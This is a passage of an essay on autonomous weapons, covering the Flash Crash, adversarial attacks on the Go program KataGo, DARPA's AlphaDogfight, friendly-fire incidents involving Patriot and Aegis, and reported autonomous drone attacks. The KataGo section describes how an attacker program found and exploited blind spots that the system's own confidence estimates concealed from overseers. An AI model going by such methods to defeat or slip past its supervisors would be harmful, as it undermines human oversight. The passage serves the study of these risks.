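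Berman's colleagues interviewed the firms that had stopped buying. Many had reached their own limits on risk or losses, or couldn't tell whether the prices on their screens were real. They couldn't trade on wrong data, and didn't necessarily want to trade even if the prices were right. Each firm's caution was reasonable, but together the firms left the market with almost no buyers. Shares in Procter & Gamble, a maker of household goods, were down 23 per cent at one point. Berman estimated that another $25 million of buying would have held them there, but within the next minute they were down 36 per cent. They then rose by more than 25 per cent in five minutes.

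### Disputes over the cause

The regulators said the crash began with the mutual fund's order. Berman conceded that the order's individual sales did not match every price move, but argued that it changed how other traders behaved over several minutes. CNNMoney named Waddell & Reed of Kansas as the company widely reported to have placed the order. The company responded that it was one of possibly 250 investors trading at the time.

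Nanex, a market data company, claimed that the fund's program never submitted orders that forced an immediate sale, but the economists Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of the program's orders were market orders, which accept the best price available. US prosecutors later charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with manipulating the E-mini market, including on the day of the crash, by placing large sell orders he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in 2016, though economists dispute how much his orders contributed to the crash.

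In a 2014 version of their study, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders, the most popular suspects, had not caused the crash but had contributed to it by demanding immediate trades ahead of others. They had records of every E-mini trade, with the account behind it, for the day of the crash and the three days before. The link between the fast traders' holdings and the price was the same during the crash as on the earlier days, while slower market makers changed their behaviour. Berman reached a similar view of the share market, where the 17 high-frequency firms he examined "did ride that wave down".

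The finding about the fast traders matters more for a battle between autonomous forces than who started the selling. Their programs took part in the crash without malfunctioning, and in the futures market they did nothing new. A firm that had tested its program on the previous three days would have found nothing wrong with it. This supports the theorists' claim that some failures come from the interaction of two systems rather than a fault in either.

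### What a market has that a battlefield lacks

The five-second pause, a kind of *circuit breaker*, worked because a single exchange handled all E-mini trading and could stop everyone at once. Five seconds was too short for most people to work out what had happened, which suggests that an automatic halt can interrupt a feedback loop before anyone understands it.

Trading in shares was harder to stop because it was spread across several exchanges. CME Group argued that when the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares, orders went to other exchanges and the shares kept falling. Most of the firms Berman's colleagues interviewed denied that the slowdowns had interfered with their trading, so this explanation is doubtful. But Berman did blame the firms' private pauses, which started at different times and in different ways. The SEC soon approved a common rule that paused trading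 in any covered share whose price moved by 10 per cent or more within five minutes. The rule paused about a dozen shares in its first few months, so smaller jolts were not especially rare, although some may have had ordinary causes. Two enemies would have to agree on a rule like this before the fighting started, and neither could make the other obey it.

Exchanges can also undo some of the damage, which armed forces cannot do once a ship has sunk. Nasdaq, another American exchange, announced that it would cancel every trade more than 60 per cent away from the earlier price. The companies behind the shares were still worth about as much as at lunchtime, so other prices could recover.

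The comparison between markets and war is weakest when a program withdraws. A trading program that stops buying makes a crash worse because the market needs buyers, but a weapon that stops shooting when its data looks strange reduces the fighting, at least until the enemy takes advantage. Defence software as cautious as the trading programs could therefore calm an exchange of fire. The Flash Crash shows that feedback between programs can happen faster than people can respond, but it doesn't show that autonomous weapons would respond to each attack with a bigger one.

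Investigators were slow to work out what had happened. E-minis trade on one exchange, and the futures regulator assembled its data in a few weeks. The SEC needed three months to do the same for shares, because every exchange kept its records in its own format. No complete record of orders existed, and even matching a trade with the price on offer at the time was very difficult, according to Berman. The data suppliers warned that nobody could reconstruct the trading to the millisecond. Two governments that accused each other of firing first, as in Leys's last crisis, might have only incomplete logs and a few hours to decide how to respond.

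### A Go program and an opponent trained to beat it

Armed forces would design programs to defeat one particular rival, which few trading firms do. The closest experiment to this comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones on a grid to surround territory and each other's stones. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) set out to defeat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program and far better than any human.

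KataGo learned by playing against itself. It chooses each move by combining a neural network's output with a search through possible continuations, and it plays better when it searches more. Wang and colleagues measured search in "visits", roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. They estimated that at 4,096 visits KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players.

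They then trained a second program, the attacker, solely to beat KataGo. It began with a randomly initialised network and played an early, weak version of KataGo, then stronger ones. The attacker could not read the numbers inside KataGo's network, but it could submit any position and see how the network would respond. When it searched ahead, it used these responses to predict KataGo's replies, instead of assuming that KataGo would play the way the attacker did.

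In the first successful attack, the attacker got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind on points, then passed as well, which ended the game with the attacker ahead. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

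The researchers trained a new attacker against the repaired program. It found a different weakness, which it exploits with what they call the cyclic attack. The attacker leads KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then surrounds it. KataGo usually fails to recognise the danger until it is too late. With 14 per cent of KataGo's training effort, this attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against the original program searching 4,096 visits per move. It still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo searched 10 million visits per move, which would take over an hour on good home equipment.

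The attacker plays Go so poorly that even amateurs beat it. KataGo had almost certainly never faced this kind of bad play in training. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before KataGo lost the ring. An officer supervising an autonomous force by watching a similar estimate would see no reason to intervene until the force was already beaten.

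Other Go programs shared KataGo's weakness. Without any further training, the same attacker won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but a person who understood the attacker's method could transfer it between programs more easily than the attacker could. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned the method by studying the attacker's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo program online more than 90 per cent of the time. He even won after giving it a head start of nine stones, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

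### Attempts to repair the weakness

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from positions typical of the cyclic attack. The original attacker soon won almost no games. After more training, the attacker won 47 per cent of 400 games against the defended program at 4,096 visits, using a slightly altered version of the same attack.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three more thorough defences. The first was over twice as much of this defensive training for newer versions of KataGo. The second was nine rounds of training in which an attacker and a defender took turns learning to beat each other. The third was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, to test whether KataGo's original design caused the weakness.

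New or retrained attackers beat all three. The figures below also show how much the results depend on search.

| Defending program | Attacker | Visits per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | First cyclic attacker | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | First cyclic attacker | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, some defensive training | Retrained cyclic attacker | 4,096 | 47% |
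| KataGo, May 2024, more defensive training | Retrained cyclic attacker | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of arms race | Last attacker of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of arms race | Newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of arms race | Newly trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer program | Retrained cyclic attacker | 65,536 | 78% |

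The defences made attacks harder. The newly trained attacker did well against the survivor of the arms race at 512 visits, already a superhuman level, but hardly ever won at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against a fixed attack takes little computing. In their arms race, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. But the defenders could not generalise. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, with differences a human player would barely notice, and none of the programs became as hard to fool as a person.

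Because changing the type of network did not help, Tseng and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from training a program mainly against itself. A program that faces only opponents that play as it does may never explore the positions it misjudges. They suggest that training against a varied population of opponents might work better, but they did not test this.

### What Go suggests about an unfamiliar enemy

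An armed force that tests its weapons against its own idea of the enemy may win nearly all its practice battles and still have a weakness that a much less capable opponent could exploit. KataGo had a similar problem. Its attacker deliberately created what the theory calls distribution shift, and the program's great strength in ordinary games had not revealed the weakness to its owners.

However, the attack depended on Wang and colleagues being able to query KataGo's network as often as they liked. Armed forces keep their targeting software secret, so an enemy would have to steal a copy or recover one from a wreck. This is plausible, given the unencrypted computer that investigators took from the Russian drone at Zaporizhzhia, but a state can reduce the risk by encrypting its software and keeping the newest versions out of minor operations. Without a copy, an enemy might do only as well as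 the KataGo attacker did against Leela Zero, though even an occasional success could be valuable in war.

Searching for weaknesses may also become easier. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that doesn't need to train an opponent before looking for situations in which a trained player does badly. It works on players of almost any design. Defenders could use such a tool on their own weapons as easily as attackers could on captured ones.

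Go is in some ways easier for the defender than combat would be. Both players see the whole board and can only make legal moves, so there are no decoys or jammed signals. A small drone also has only seconds and little computing power to choose an action, so it is probably nearer the low-search end of the table. But KataGo did not change between games, while an army could update its software after its first defeat. Defences that are easy to build against a known attack would therefore help it more in the second battle than in the first.

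The experiments make a sudden, lopsided defeat more plausible, but they don't show how a government would react to one, because a Go game ends when one side loses. A government whose autonomous force collapsed minutes after its own software forecast victory might accept the loss because no soldiers had died. Or it might suspect sabotage and escalate before its remaining weapons failed in the same way.

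### AlphaDogfight

In August 2020, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, staged a contest much closer to combat. Eight teams entered programs that flew simulated F-16 fighters in close-range dogfights. Potomac Officers Club's *Heron Systems' AI Algorithm Tops DARPA's Virtual Aerial Combat Competition* lists the teams as Heron Systems (a small Maryland company), Lockheed Martin, Aurora Flight Sciences, PhysicsAI, Perspecta Labs, EpiSys Science, SoarTech and the Georgia Tech Research Institute.

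Host's *Heron Systems' AI defeats human pilot in US DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials* reports that the programs first flew against five opponents written by the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. They then fought each other. Four remained after this stage, HotHardware's *DARPA's AlphaDogfight Aerial Competition Results In Flawless AI Victory* reports, and Heron's program won. On 20 August it beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot, call sign Banger, 5–0. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) credited "aggressive and precise maneuvers" that the pilot could not match.

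The aircraft could use only their nose guns. Fortune (2020) describes the simulated gun as essentially a laser beam, which would have made aiming simpler than with real bullets. According to *AI Versus Ace*, Heron had trained its program by reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, for the equivalent of about 12 years of combat experience. Banger wore a virtual-reality headset and could not feel the aircraft move. In Sandboxx's *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight*, Heron's representative acknowledged that the format put Banger at a disadvantage.

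Heron's program beat the other programs with a tactic that human pilots train to avoid. The Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations* reports that it turned straight towards its opponent, fired as the two aircraft closed, and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. American pilots in training must normally stay at least 500 feet apart and may not attack head-on. These rules prevent accidents, but they also make sense in combat, according to the article, because a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the debris.

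Two aircraft closing at 1,600 kilometres an hour, a speed chosen here for illustration, cover 500 feet in about a third of a second and 100 feet in less than a tenth. No supervisor could veto a manoeuvre in that time. If two programs with Heron's tactics met, each would depend on the other to turn away, or at least not to turn in the same direction.

The tactic followed from what the teams trained their programs to do. Heron's program had no instinct for self-preservation, and the contest evidently allowed close passes. Engineers could forbid such passes, or penalize the loss of the aircraft heavily enough in training that the program avoided them. But an air force might hesitate to do this if a rival had not, since the rival's unrestricted program would then have an advantage. The contest gives some support to the theorists' worry about a race toward less and less cautious machines, although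 it was a tournament with a prize for winning and no penalty for starting a war.

In a tense but peaceful encounter, the same behaviour would be hard to interpret. A pilot who saw an uncrewed fighter turn directly towards him would have good reason to think it was attacking, whether or not it had orders to fire, and he would have only a second or two to respond.

### From the simulator to real aircraft

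The simulator gave the programs perfect information, as The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020) reports. They did not have to find the enemy with a faulty radar, tell an F-16 from a decoy, or work out whether someone was feeding them false signals. Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who ran the programme at DARPA, worried that a winning program might have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact" in the simulation. If so, its advantage would disappear in a real aircraft. According to Breaking Defense (2020), DARPA officials claimed only that the programs could credibly fly a simple one-on-one gun fight, and said the technology was far from ready for combat.

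Programs have since flown real fighters. In 2023 a program controlled the X-62A, a modified F-16, in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16 over California. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could take over at any moment. DARPA publicised the flights in 2024 but did not announce who had won. In 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab let Centaur, a program from the German company Helsing, fly a Gripen E in longer-range exercises, where pilots fight with missiles and may never see each other. One was against a crewed Gripen. Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft and advised the pilot when to fire, so a human remained in the loop for the attack.

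Flying real aircraft removes some of the simulator's simplifications, because the program has to deal with real engines, weather and delays, but it still doesn't face an enemy. In both trials the opposing crew belonged to the same test effort, and everyone had agreed beforehand how close the aircraft could come and how to stop. Nobody had spent months in secret training an opponent to find the program's worst mistake, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo.

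## Automated air defences that fired on the wrong target

Air-defence crews have used automated weapons in war since the 1980s, without the safety pilots and agreed distances of the test flights over California. They have shot down friendly or civilian aircraft a few times, and official investigators have reconstructed the worst cases in enough detail to show where the mistakes began.

### What the operator of a Patriot sees

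The Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its computer combines successive radar detections of an object into a *track*, a running record of the object's position and movement, and compares the track with stored descriptions of different threats. In a process called *identification friend or foe* (IFF), the battery also sends a coded radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. The system treats a missing reply as evidence that the aircraft is hostile, although a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder would also fail to reply.

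The operator sees the computer's classification as a symbol on a screen. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode the battery won't fire until the operator authorises it, which puts the operator in the loop. In automatic mode it fires unless the operator stops it, which puts the operator on the loop. In either mode the operator can abort a missile in flight.

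John Hawley is an engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot for the US Army for more than 35 years. He traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system designed to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where there is much more to hit by mistake, and the Army first advised crews to leave the automatic mode off. Crews began to use it in the 1991 Gulf War, because intercepting a ballistic missile involves too many steps in too little time for a person to control each one. There were stories of near misses with friendly aircraft but no accidents, and the Army came home very confident. Hawley warned about this confidence in a 1992 paper. Years later, an Army investigator told him that he had predicted everything that happened to the Patriot in 2003.

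### The Patriot accidents of 2003

Shortly before midnight GMT on 22 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile hit the second of two British Tornado jets returning to their base in Kuwait. The jet had just begun to descend, and both crew members were killed. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. An American crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the Tornado marked with the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They checked its identification friend or foe (IFF) signal and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and their rules allowed them to fire in self-defence.

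The inquiry listed eight contributory factors without ranking them, and some concerned equipment. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit didn't display. The Patriot's software identified anti-radiation missiles by criteria broad enough to cover models from around the world, not just the few that Iraq might have owned, and an ordinary descent towards an airfield met those criteria.

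Other factors were procedural. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted IFF code, but nobody had loaded the codes into this battery. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider air picture. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was cut off from its headquarters, not that it chose its own targets. The crew's training had taught them to fire early and had barely covered false alarms. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators found no negligence.

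Commanders responded by having batteries keep their launchers on standby, so the computers could stay in automatic mode but nothing would fire until somebody switched a launcher to ready. In Hawley's account, this precaution led to the next accident. On 2 April radar interference produced a track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the battalion ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. He had forgotten, or never knew, that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired at once. The interceptor switched on its seeker, found no missile, and homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 fighter instead, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, who was the third airman to die.

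US Central Command instead concluded that two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet itself for a missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Each site's report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Central Command did not explain how so many people had confused a plane with something much faster. The agreement between the batteries may have been weak evidence that they were right, since two copies of the same software can make the same mistake. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) also describes the F/A-18 as misclassified, which is closer to Central Command's version than Hawley's account ten years later. The Army's full findings are classified, so outsiders can't determine whether people ordered this attack or set it off unintentionally.

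The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in the war and found three main shortfalls. IFF had worked very badly, as it had in many exercises before the war. Air-defence units shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". The Patriot's operating rules were largely automatic, which suited a heavy missile attack but not airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more control.

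### Iran Air 655

The cruiser USS Vincennes had better information than the Patriot crews, but its crew still shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988. The ship's Aegis system, which tracks aircraft and controls the ship's weapons, had tracked the airliner largely correctly.

The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off at 10:17 a.m. from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that both civilian and military aircraft used. According to Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]*, the ship's data tapes recorded a steady climb and a civilian transponder code. But members of the crew reported a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* reports that they also told the captain, Will Rogers, that the aircraft was descending towards them at a fighter's speed. About seven minutes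 after take-off, with the airliner nine miles away, Rogers ordered the launch of two missiles. All 290 people aboard died. Seconds earlier, the crew of another American ship, USS Sides, had judged the aircraft harmless.

The display may have contributed to the error. According to Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History*, Aegis had changed the airliner's track number and given the old one to an American jet descending over the Gulf of Oman. When Rogers asked about the old number, he heard that the aircraft was descending, but the report described the American jet. This account is second-hand, but it would explain how people looking at good data could pass on a false report. The defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, promised psychological testing for Aegis operators and changes to the displays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

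The Navy attributed most of the error to people under stress. Investigators faulted one officer for not checking the information he gave the captain, but the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) includes an order from Carlucci withdrawing an administrative censure, and nobody was disciplined. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reports that Admiral William Crowe, the country's top officer, said Rogers never received the clear evidence he thought he needed that the aircraft had not come to join the fight. Like the Tornado crew, the airliner's pilots were under suspicion until evidence cleared them. At 360 knots, the speed given in the airport's account, they were about a minute and a half from the ship.

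### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is unwarranted reliance on an automated system. Hawley says it causes people to stop monitoring the system properly and do whatever it recommends. He began studying it in Patriot units after a general asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He blamed the institution more than the operators, because Patriot units had a culture of "trusting the system without question" and put inexperienced people in key positions. He later concluded that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, even if the crew can veto every shot.

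The Tornado case fits this description best, since the crew accepted a wrong classification. But bias is easy to see in hindsight. The crew had checked the IFF, they had no second source of information, and a real anti-radiation missile could have killed them. A sceptical crew might well have fired too. In the F/A-18 case, as Hawley tells it, the officer misunderstood what his order would make the battery do, which is a different mistake from trusting a bad recommendation.

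The Vincennes case is close to the opposite of automation bias, because the system was largely right and the crew would have done better to believe it. Teaching operators to distrust their screens might therefore have saved the Tornado but not the airliner. Operators need to know when a system is likely to be wrong, which is much harder to teach. A few accidents also cannot show how common over-trust is, because there is no record of how often crews correctly ignored a false alarm or wrongly ignored a real one.

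The most famous person to ignore a false alarm was Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who dismissed his warning system's report of five American missiles on 26 September 1983. The system's satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket flames. Petrov doubted the report because he distrusted the new system, it showed so few missiles, and the ground radars had detected nothing. Even so, he later said he had thought the odds of a real attack were about even.

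Petrov had advantages that the Patriot crew lacked. As an engineer he knew the system's weaknesses, he had a second kind of sensor to consult, and a warhead from the United States would have taken up to half an hour to arrive. He also did not control any missiles. If he had passed the warning on as genuine, his superiors would still have had to decide what to do, so the popular claim that he single-handedly prevented a nuclear war is too strong. His good judgement still matters, but it is unclear how much he could have used it if he had had only one minute and the missile had appeared to be coming at him.

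### The successes that nobody counts

One objection to these cases is that people remember them because they were dramatic. Boards of inquiry don't report on missiles that an automated system correctly destroyed. The Defense Science Board found that in 2003 Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. It counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused any damage.

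The failure rate can be calculated per engagement or per sortie. Hawley divides the two accidents by the 11 times that American Patriots engaged a target, which gives 18 per cent. That rate is the more useful one for an operator deciding whether to believe the symbol on the screen. The danger to a pilot on any one flight was far smaller, because coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the war, or about 20,500 for each friendly aircraft the Patriots shot down.

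The two figures are so far apart because there were about 4,500 friendly sorties for each enemy missile. Even if the software had recognised every missile and misclassified only one friendly flight in 4,500, it would have produced about nine false alarms alongside the nine real ones. A crew that trusted every alarm would have been wrong about half the time.

Alarms from the same software would be much less reliable in a crisis before a war, when almost everything on the screen is harmless, than in a war in which the enemy had thousands of drones in the air and most alarms were true. A mistaken first shot would also do the most political damage during such a crisis.

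It would not have been safe to stop firing either. According to slides from a military technology class published by MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), shooting down a friendly aircraft might kill fewer than ten people, while failing to stop a missile could kill thousands. An Iraqi Al Samoud missile took three or four minutes to reach its target. A commander could reasonably accept some accidents in exchange for protection from missiles, and Hawley agrees that a mass missile attack would overwhelm people who tried to approve every shot.

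Near misses also go uncounted, as successes do, and leaving them out makes automated defences look safer. People make similar mistakes without automated weapons. In 1994 two American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq shot down two US Army helicopters after checking them by eye, killing 26 people. The War Zone's *Tragic Friendly Fire Incidents Are Nothing New In Modern Air Warfare* reports that investigators found both human and technical failures.

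### Recent friendly fire

The best-documented recent case also involved Aegis. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea as it came in to land on an aircraft carrier. Its two crew members ejected and survived. About a minute later the pilot of a second jet saw another missile turn towards him. He lit the afterburners, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind his jet.

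The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* gives the Navy's findings. The ship's crew mistook the jets for cruise missiles like those the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, had fired at the carrier group that night. The identification friend or foe (IFF) system and the data link to other forces kept failing, and the sailors on watch did not know the IFF was out. Navy officials later said the IFF problem involved software and affected other ships. There were human causes too. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group, and its crew either ignored or didn't hear calls to cease fire. Automation helped to mislead the crew, but the captain decided to fire, and Task & Purpose quotes the investigators' conclusion that the decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent".

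Much less is known about the loss of three American F-15E jets over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, during the US war against Iran. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences, which suggests another ground-based system. But people familiar with the incident told Air & Space Forces Magazine that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*). There appear to be no published findings, so it is too early to count this as a failure of automation.

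A Danish case involved no reported automation. On 28 September 2025, after a series of unexplained drone sightings, soldiers at the Borris range fired 43 shots at what they took for a drone, according to sUAS News' *‘They just shot at a plane’* (2026). The military first said that an airliner had passed about ten minutes before the shots, but later revised the timing and conceded that the airliner might have been passing at 2,800 metres when the soldiers fired, according to Antena 3's *Danemarca ar fi încercat să doboare un avion de pasageri*.

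### If the other side had been an enemy

These accidents are an imperfect guide to a battle between two autonomous forces, which could be more or less dangerous than they suggest. An enemy would jam radars and imitate friendly aircraft, which would make classification harder. But some mistakes would matter less. A battery that mistook an enemy drone for an enemy missile would still be firing at a legitimate target. The serious mistakes would be firing on nearby airliners, neutral ships and crewed aircraft.

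In nearly all the cases the target did not shoot back. The exception came during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 south of Najaf. The pilot, who may have thought the radar was Iraqi, fired a radar-seeking missile that disabled the battery but injured no one. In the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, said the pilot had done the right thing. The battery had treated the aircraft as a threat, and the pilot reasonably did the same. The fight ended after one exchange because both belonged to the same military. Two hostile forces would have had no such reason to stop, and autonomous ones could have kept fighting before anyone asked what had started it.

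Governments also treat allies and enemies differently after such accidents. The British and American investigators of the Tornado accident shared witnesses and wreckage. After Iran Air 655, American officials said that Iran bore much of the responsibility, while Iran's government called the attack deliberate. Still, the deaths of 290 civilians did not start a larger war. Iran accepted a ceasefire in its war with Iraq about two weeks later, and some historians think its leaders took the attack as a sign that the United States was about to join the war against them. If so, misunderstanding the accident made them more cautious.

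After the F/A-18 accident, the US Air Force took away the Patriot crews' authority to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask, so the order effectively took the Patriots out of the war. The order did no harm because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that the Patriots needed to stop. An army under attack from another autonomous force could not switch off its defences as safely.

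## Autonomous weapons in combat so far

A Patriot air-defense system has a crew beside it who can at least try to stop it. Since 2020, UN experts, Ukrainian officials and a drone maker have reported attacks by small drones that allegedly found their targets without being in contact with an operator. News reports described several of these attacks as the first of their kind. The strength of each claim as evidence of autonomy depends on who made it, what that person could have observed, and which part of the attack a human still decided.

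### Why jamming favours onboard targeting

The pilot of a small attack drone normally depends on two radio links, one that carries commands to the drone and one that carries video back. A jammer drowns out both signals with noise. Jamming works best near the end of the flight, when the drone is far from its crew's transmitter and close to the enemy's jammer, so the pilot tends to lose control in the last seconds before impact.

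Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now studies combat lessons for a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider that crews often lose the signal before the drone hits its target. He blamed both Russian jamming and the way manufacturers build the drones. The Hornet, a strike drone that communicates through a Starlink terminal, can lose the satellite in a steep dive even without jamming. Software that keeps the drone on course after the signal drops solves both problems. Amy McAuliffe, a weapons specialist at the University of Notre Dame, wrote in Salon that in November 2025 a Ukrainian drone continued towards what was probably a Russian tank after its link failed.

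Jamming also blocks satellite navigation, but a drone can find its way without it by comparing the view from its camera with stored pictures of the ground. The American Tomahawk cruise missile did this in the 1980s, according to *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a study by the Molfar Intelligence Institute and the Ukrainian news site AIN. The computers needed for this have since become very cheap. The Nvidia module that investigators keep finding in Russian drones costs a few hundred dollars.

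A drone that needs no radio link can fly without an antenna, which makes it harder to detect. Most Ukrainian drone detectors work by picking up control signals, so they miss drones that use none, according to Mediafax's *Dezvăluire. Rușii folosesc drone complet autonome, invizibile pentru detectoare și interferențele electromagnetice*. Armies would therefore want such drones even if jamming stopped.

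Armies can counter jamming without letting software choose the target. Both sides also fly drones on a thin fibre-optic cable, which radio jammers can't block, although the cable limits the range and can snag. Terminal guidance is another solution, and the operator still chooses the target. Labour and distance are stronger reasons to let software choose. Ukraine has the smaller army and hopes that one person will eventually run many drones, and a drone that finds its own targets can hunt where no radio link or cable reaches.

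### Following a target and choosing one

In terminal guidance, a person first marks a target in an image. In each new frame, the software finds the patch that best matches the marked one and steers to keep it in the centre. It doesn't need to recognise what the target is. Its typical mistake is to switch to something similar nearby after smoke or a tree has hidden the target.

Software that chooses its own targets relies on categories it learned in training, without a person first marking a target. It can therefore make a mistake before the attack begins, by identifying something else as a tank in a place where no person has looked.

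One module on sale in Ukraine takes over flying for the last 500 metres, according to Salon. At an illustrative speed of 100 kilometres an hour, that is 18 seconds of flight. The manufacturer also advertises more advanced modules that it claims can provide full autonomy.

Some attacks fall between the two categories. In June 2025 Ukraine used trucks to smuggle drones close to Russian air bases, and it says they hit 41 aircraft. Ukraine also says that when some of the drones lost their signal, software kept them on their planned routes and set off their warheads when it detected a target. People had chosen the bases and planned the routes, so the software only had to confirm that an expected target was there.

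### Libya, 2020

The oldest of the disputed claims comes from the final report of a UN panel that monitored sanctions on Libya, sent with its *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021). The panel reported that as forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar retreated from Tripoli in 2020, uncrewed aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down his troops and convoys. The Kargu-2 is a Turkish quadcopter that dives onto its target and explodes. A person can pilot it, or it can steer itself by machine vision. The panel wrote that the government side had programmed these weapons to attack "without requiring data connectivity".

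Several publications concluded that robots had killed people on their own for the first time. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints the relevant paragraphs and an article by James Vincent of The Verge, who points out that the panel never said this outright. A weapon that can work without a link to an operator may still have had one in this attack, and the panel's use of "or" means that ordinary piloted drones may have done the hunting. Vincent thinks the panel's mention of "significant casualties" refers to the retreating troops. But the sentence seems to be about Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems, which would make the evidence for human deaths even weaker.

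The experts Vincent interviewed disagreed. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare, thought the panel "heavily implies" that machine-learning software selected targets. Jack McDonald of King's College London accepted that the Kargu-2 could work that way but saw no proof that it had. He also noted that missiles and howitzers were used in the same battle, which makes it hard to attribute a death to any one weapon. The question may never be settled because, as Kallenborn pointed out, a Kargu-2 attacking by itself looks exactly like one with a pilot.

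Even on the strongest reading of the evidence, only one side in Libya used autonomous weapons. The panel reported that jamming had neutralised Haftar's drones. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) adds that the conflict was apparently not international, so it was not a battle between two states either.

### Ten quadcopters near Chasiv Yar

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, told New Scientist about a combat test from about two years earlier. Ten quadcopters reportedly cut their communications, searched for targets with onboard software and attacked what they found. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* reports that he was speaking at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test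 near Chasiv Yar, a heavily contested town west of Bakhmut.

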